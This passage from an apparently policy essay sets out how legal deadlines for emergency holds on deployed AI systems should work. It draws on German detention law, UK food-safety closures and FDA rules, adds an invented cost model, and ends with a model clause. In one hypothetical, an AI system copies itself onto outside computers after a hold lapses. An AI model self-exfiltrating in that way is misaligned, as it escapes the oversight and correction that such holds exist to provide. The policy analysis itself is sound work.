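Anthropic requires data from Fable's customers to be kept for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. That is long enough for a first hearing, but if a judge confirmed a hold for two months, the company might delete the relevant logs before the next hearing. The regulator's order should therefore stop any deletion as soon as it takes effect. Since the logs may contain medical notes or business secrets, only the court's expert should see them in full, and only for the period in dispute.

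## What happens to the hold when the limit passes

Even with judges on call, some deadlines will pass without a ruling, for example because a judge falls ill or the regulator files late. The law must specify whether the AI system then comes back or stays off, and existing rules differ. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act*, if the Homeland Security Secretary does not answer a developer's request within five days, the request fails and the model stays offline. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also has five days to answer a company that appeals against the detention of its food, though an FDA official decides the appeal rather than a judge. If the FDA misses that limit, the detention is "deemed terminated", according to FindLaw's *When does FDA have to issue a decision on an appeal?*, and the company gets its food back.

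### Four rules for a missed deadline

A legislature has at least four options:

- the hold lapses, and the developer may restore the system at once;
- the hold continues until a judge rules, however long that takes;
- the full hold ends, but milder conditions replace it, such as monitoring or restricted access;
- a judge extends the hold once for a short fixed period, after which it lapses unless a judge has confirmed it.

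The argument for letting the hold lapse is that the state should bear the consequences of its own delay, because it decides how many judges to employ and when its regulators file. Germany applies this reasoning even to people suspected of serious crimes. Jung, Petrick and colleagues (2021), in *Developments in German Criminal Law*, describe a man who entered pre-trial detention in Dresden in November 2016, accused of aggravated blackmail and forming a criminal organisation. The court received the indictment the following April but had too many cases to set a trial date, and the main proceedings did not open until December 2017. The regional courts approved his continued detention, but in 2018 the Federal Constitutional Court held that a court's overload does not justify keeping someone in detention.

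This strictness means that some strongly suspected people go free. According to German Judges' Association figures in a Bundestag document, courts released 50 such people from pre-trial detention in 2025 because the courts had not finished their cases in time. But Justiz NRW's *Untersuchungshaftstatistik* (2026) records that pre-trial detention ended for 6,098 people that year in North Rhine-Westphalia alone, one of Germany's 16 states. Even if all 50 releases had happened there, they would have been fewer than one in 100 of that total. German courts evidently meet the limit in nearly every case. The figures are less reassuring for AI, because one dangerous model could do more harm than 50 released suspects.

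Germany uses a lapse rule for urgent seizures of printed material, as it does for urgent surveillance. Under the Code of Criminal Procedure, in the translation on Gesetze im Internet, a prosecutor's order to seize a book lapses unless a court confirms it within three days. Only a court may order the seizure of a newspaper or magazine. The publisher can avoid the seizure by leaving out the offending part, much as a developer might keep a model running by switching off one function.

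Letting a hold continue until the court rules protects the public from the court's backlog. Under Britain's *Food Safety Act 1990*, an official who finds an imminent risk to health can close a restaurant's kitchen at once. The closure lapses unless the official applies to a court within three days, counting the day of the notice. If the official applies in time, the kitchen stays closed until the court decides or the official drops the application. Diners therefore stay protected during a delay that they did not cause and that does not make the kitchen safer.

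However, this section of the *Food Safety Act 1990* sets no deadline for the court, and only the owner loses money if the court is slow. Owners have another way to reopen, because the authority must end the closure within three days of being satisfied that the danger has gone. If an owner asks for this, the authority must answer within 14 days. An AI developer could use a similar rule after patching a fault, though a hidden flaw in a model is harder to check for than a rat infestation. Article 79 of the EU AI Act favours the authority more than a rule that simply lets the hold continue, since it treats a ban as justified if no one objects.

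Milder conditions are a middle option between a full shutdown and no restriction. In Germany, a judge can suspend a detention warrant and instead make the suspect report to the police, stay in one area or deposit money. The judge must order detention again if the suspect seriously breaks these conditions or new circumstances require it. In the German case, a judge chooses the conditions, but no judge has ruled when a hold on an AI system passes its deadline. The regulator could write fallback conditions, such as a usage cap, into its original order. They would need their own end date, because otherwise the regulator could miss the deadline on purpose and keep the system restricted indefinitely.

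England and Wales allow a short extension for closing premises that cause serious nuisance or disorder. Under the *Anti-social Behaviour, Crime and Policing Act 2014* (2014), as it stood in July 2024, a police inspector or local council can bar people from a building for 24 hours, or 48 with a senior official's approval. The police or council must then apply to a magistrates' court, whether or not anyone objects, and the court must hear the case within 48 hours of the notice. Christmas Day does not count. If the court is not ready to order a longer closure, it has two options:

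- It can continue the notice for up to 48 hours if the danger of nuisance or disorder still makes this necessary.
- It can adjourn for up to 14 days so that the occupier or owner can prepare a case, and keep the building closed meanwhile.

If the court does neither, the notice runs out. This is very close to a provisional hold with a judge's deadline, although the notice is milder than a complete shutdown because it cannot bar the owner or residents. A court-ordered closure can last three months, and extensions can bring the total to six.

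A judge who grants an extension has at least looked at the case and taken responsibility for the delay. But busy judges might grant one every time, turning a 72-hour limit into 120 hours in practice. Requiring judges to write down what evidence is missing, and why, would make it harder to grant extensions routinely. The law still needs a rule for when no judge is available to grant one.

### A cost model with invented figures

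In a simple model, whether to continue a hold depends on three quantities: the probability *p* that the danger is real, the harm *H* per hour if it is real and the system runs, and the harm *C* per hour from keeping the system offline. Another hour offline does harm *C* whether or not the danger is real. Another hour online does harm *H* only if the danger is real, so the average harm is *pH*. Continuing the hold therefore does less harm on average than letting it lapse when *pH* > *C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/*H*.

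As an invented example, suppose a hold costs $2 million an hour. If the danger would cause $500 million of harm an hour, continuing the hold costs less than lifting it whenever *p* is above 0.4%. If the danger would cause $5 million of harm an hour, *p* has to be above 40%.

The same method can test milder conditions. Suppose a usage cap prevents 90% of the harm and costs users a tenth as much as a full hold. Its hourly cost is then 0.1*pH* + 0.1*C*. With a 5% probability that the danger is real, the average hourly costs are:

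| Harm per hour if the danger is real | No restriction | Usage cap | Full hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $0.25 million | $0.225 million | $2 million |
| $100 million | $5 million | $0.7 million | $2 million |
| $500 million | $25 million | $2.7 million | $2 million |

On these assumptions, the cap is the cheapest choice when *pH* is between about $0.22 million and $18 million an hour. That wide range is a good argument for milder conditions, but it depends on the cap working. If the cap prevented only half the harm, it would cost $2.7 million in the middle row, and a full hold would be cheaper.

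The model treats every hour alike, which is wrong for irreversible harm. Suppose an AI system might copy itself onto outside computers soon after coming back online, causing $50 billion of damage that no later ruling could undo. Waiting ten more hours for a judge would cost $20 million, so the wait would be worthwhile if the chance of that damage was above 0.04%. A hold can also do irreversible harm, for example if a hospital patient dies because of the outage.

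The model also treats the length of the delay as fixed, although the choice of rule affects it. If courts expect a hold to lapse, they will usually give the case priority. If letting holds continue delayed rulings by ten days, each hold would cost another $480 million at $2 million an hour. Continuation could therefore cost more over many cases, even if it looks cheaper in a single late one.

The biggest practical problem is estimating *p*. Nobody can reliably distinguish a 0.2% chance from a 0.8% chance, yet the two lead to opposite decisions under the model when the threshold is 0.4%. And if a regulator imagined harm of $2 trillion an hour, a one-in-a-million chance would reach the threshold.

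The reason for a missed deadline can be evidence about *p*. A regulator with convincing proof of danger has a strong reason to file on time, so a late filing suggests that its case may be weak, while a delay caused by a judge's illness is not evidence about the model. This difference supports the rule in the *Food Safety Act 1990*, under which a closure lapses if the official is late but continues if the court is late.

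### Ways round the limit

A regulator whose hold ends on Monday could issue another on Tuesday. The US Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not do this, in a case involving 37 consecutive trading suspensions. But a regulator can also change its reasons between orders, for example by citing a jailbreak in the first and saving a suspicion of foreign espionage for the second. The remedy is to require the regulator to include every ground it knows about in its first order, and to allow a new hold only on evidence it could not reasonably have presented before.

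Developers can evade a hold in a similar way if the order names only one version of a model, by releasing a nearly identical version under a new name. An order should therefore cover later versions with the same fault, and a judge should settle any dispute about whether a later version still has it.

Courts can also prolong a hold by confirming it repeatedly. When German courts detain someone before trial to prevent further crimes, the detention may last no more than one year, even if there are good reasons to extend it. An AI law could set a similar maximum for the confirmed periods combined, after which the regulator would need a final decision that the system was unlawful or dangerous.

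An appeal by the regulator can keep a system offline after a judge has lifted the hold. The Czech Constitutional Court objected to prosecutors using appeals to delay the release of acquitted defendants. German law is broader and does not let an appeal delay any release from pre-trial detention once a court has revoked the warrant. In England and Wales, the police have 21 days to appeal if magistrates refuse to close a building, but the *Anti-social Behaviour, Crime and Policing Act 2014* does not keep the building closed in the meantime.

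An absolute ban on such delays may be too strict for AI. If the first judge has misunderstood the evidence and the harm would be irreversible, the regulator should be able to ask a higher judge for a pause of perhaps 24 hours. The higher judge would have to order that pause, since an appeal alone would not stop the system from returning to use.

Informal pressure is harder to prevent because it may leave no order for a court to review. After a hold lapses, an official could phone the developer and suggest that it would be wise to keep the system offline. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The letters mentioned possible prosecution, and after police officers visited to ask what the distributor had done, the distributor stopped selling the books. The US Supreme Court held that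 this was unlawful censorship, although the commission had no power to ban a book.

In that case, the publishers sued after the distributor complied. An AI law could likewise let customers challenge pressure that a developer has accepted. It could also require officials to put in writing any request that a system stay offline, state that compliance is voluntary, and send the court a copy. This would not stop every informal phone call, but officials would take a risk by making a request in secret.

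A regulator may also file late on purpose if it loses nothing by doing so. German prosecutors who urgently freeze someone's assets must normally ask a court within a week to confirm the order, but the provision does not specify what happens if they miss that deadline. If a hold lapses automatically, the regulator has no advantage in filing late. It could still file an almost empty case on time and complete it later, so only a file with enough evidence for a hearing should count as meeting the deadline.

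A last-minute filing can also prolong a hold. Under Germany's six-month limit on pre-trial detention, the clock stops if the case file reaches the higher regional court before the limit expires, so the suspect stays in detention until that court decides. An AI law can avoid this by giving the judge a separate deadline that starts when the file arrives.

### After a lapse

A lapse ends the restriction but does not establish that the system is safe. The 50 people whom German courts released in 2025 still faced their criminal cases. An AI regulator could likewise continue its investigation, demand documents and seek a final ban. It could also ask a court for an order before stopping the system again. The FDA has a similar option for detained food. *Administrative Detention of Food for Human or Animal Consumption* (Federal Register, 2004) explains that the appeal to the agency ends if the government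 goes to court to seize the food or obtain an injunction.

New evidence may justify a new hold. Suppose a hold imposed because of a jailbreak lapses on Monday because the regulator filed late, and on Thursday a hospital reports an attack that used the same jailbreak. The regulator should be able to impose a new hold, since the report is new evidence of actual harm. Resubmitting the original test results would not be enough.

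The public may misunderstand the lapse of a hold. The developer might advertise it as proof of safety, while nervous customers might assume that the system is still dangerous. The court could publish a short notice explaining that the time ran out without a ruling. The developer would remain responsible for its decision to restore the system, and could choose to fix the fault first.

### Compensation

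Germany compensates people for detention that turns out to have been unjustified, even if no official did anything wrong. Under the *Gesetz über die Entschädigung für Strafverfolgungsmaßnahmen* (1971), a person can normally claim if a court acquits them or refuses to open a trial, or if the authorities drop the case. The state covers proven financial losses above €25. If a court ordered the detention, the state also pays €75 for each day or part of a day for the loss of liberty itself.

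The person loses the claim if they caused the detention deliberately or through gross negligence. They may also lose it if they talked to investigators but concealed important facts that would have helped them. They do not lose it for staying silent or failing to appeal. In an AI case, a developer that hid reassuring test results could hardly expect payment for a hold those results would have prevented.

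The German justice ministry proposed higher payments for wrongful detention in July 2026. According to BRAK's *Stellungnahme Nr. 54* (2026), the response of Germany's Federal Bar, the daily rate would rise to €100, and to €150 from the 183rd day. Someone wrongly detained for 200 days would receive €20,900 for the loss of liberty instead of €15,000. BRAK welcomes the increase but criticises the law for concentrating almost entirely on detention and neglecting other serious measures, such as long asset freezes. The existing law covers financial losses from freezes, seizures and temporary bans on practising an occupation, but claimants have to prove those losses, and BRAK wants to make that easier.

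These rules apply to criminal investigations, not to a regulator's order against a business. To get damages for such an order under Germany's general law on official liability, a company must normally prove that an official was at fault. It can also lose its claim if it carelessly failed to challenge the order in court. A developer that spent three weeks negotiating instead of going to court could therefore receive no damages, whereas a wrongly detained person could still claim without having appealed.

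EU law also makes it hard for companies to recover losses caused by an unlawful decision. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two electrical equipment makers, Schneider and Legrand, and an EU court later annulled the decision. Schneider claimed about €1.66 billion, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that it could recover only some of the costs of taking part in a renewed merger investigation. The Commission had seriously violated Schneider's right to be heard, but the Court did not accept that this had caused the company's main loss.

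The *Food Safety Act 1990* is much more generous to businesses. The authority must pay for losses from an emergency closure unless it applied to the court within three days and the court finds that the health risk existed when the closure began. The authority must therefore pay even if it made an honest mistake about the risk. Cleaning the kitchen before the hearing does not automatically entitle the owner to payment, because the court can still find that the original closure was justified.

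The *Anti-social Behaviour, Crime and Policing Act 2014* protects the authorities more than the food law does. The police and councils are generally immune from damages for negligence, but not for acting in bad faith or violating human rights. A court may award public money to someone who lost income because of a closure, but only if they had no connection with the behaviour that caused it and, if they own the premises, took reasonable steps to prevent it. Unlike under the food law, a neighbouring shop can claim as well as the owner. Similar wording in an AI law would let a hospital claim for its own losses from a hold.

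Full compensation for a hold on an AI system could be very expensive. At the invented cost of $2 million an hour, a 72-hour hold would cost $144 million, and a regulator facing that bill might hesitate to stop a dangerous model. But if the state pays nothing, the regulator has less reason to check its evidence. The state could compromise by paying for every hour after the limit, when the regulator has no excuse for keeping the system offline, and for earlier hours only if the regulator had no reasonable grounds to act.

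### A model clause

In plain words, a law could provide:

1. **Trigger.** The regulator may order a provisional hold without a judge's prior approval if specific facts give it reasonable grounds to suspect that a deployed AI system will cause deaths, serious injuries or major damage before a judge could rule. It must choose the mildest measure that is likely to prevent the harm.
2. **The regulator's limit.** Within 24 hours of the order, the regulator must send the judge and the developer its grounds and a complete evidence file, including any evidence in the developer's favour. If it does not, the hold lapses.
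3. **The judge's limit.** The judge must hear both sides and decide within 48 hours of receiving the file.
4. **The judge's options.** The judge may lift the hold, replace it with milder restrictions, or confirm it for up to 21 days. If essential evidence is missing, the judge may instead extend the hold once, for up to 48 hours, with written reasons.
5. **Expiry.** If the judge has done none of these things by the limit, the hold lapses. An extended hold lapses when the extension ends, unless the judge has confirmed it or replaced it with milder restrictions.
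6. **New holds and appeals.** The regulator may not order another hold over the same danger without new evidence that it could not reasonably have presented before. An appeal does not keep the system offline unless a higher judge orders a pause, which may last no more than 24 hours.
7. **Compensation.** The state pays for losses from every hour that the hold remains in force after the limit. It pays for the whole hold if a judge finds that the regulator had no reasonable grounds for it.

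Under this clause, the US government would have had until 17:21 on Saturday 13 June 2026 to send a judge its evidence against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The judge would have had to decide by 17:21 on Monday, or by 17:21 on Wednesday if the deadline was extended.

How the time is split between the regulator and the judge is open to dispute. The clause reverses the Czech limits to give the judge an extra day to question experts. A small regulator might reasonably want 48 hours too, but customers would then wait longer for a ruling. The 21 days are also a matter of judgement. They should give an expert time to test the system, although a complicated fault could take longer.

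The trigger's low standard of proof is also contestable, because it will lead to more mistaken holds than requiring proof of an imminent catastrophe would. Critics of the regulator might accept the lower standard only if compensation were more generous than in the seventh paragraph.

The most disputed choice would probably be to let the hold lapse when the judge, not the regulator, is late. A legislature that feared irreversible harm could let the hold continue in that case, or replace it with a usage cap for a week. Either change would protect the public if the danger was real, but it would also leave a developer and its customers under a restriction that no judge had approved, even though the regulator and the developer had both met their deadlines.
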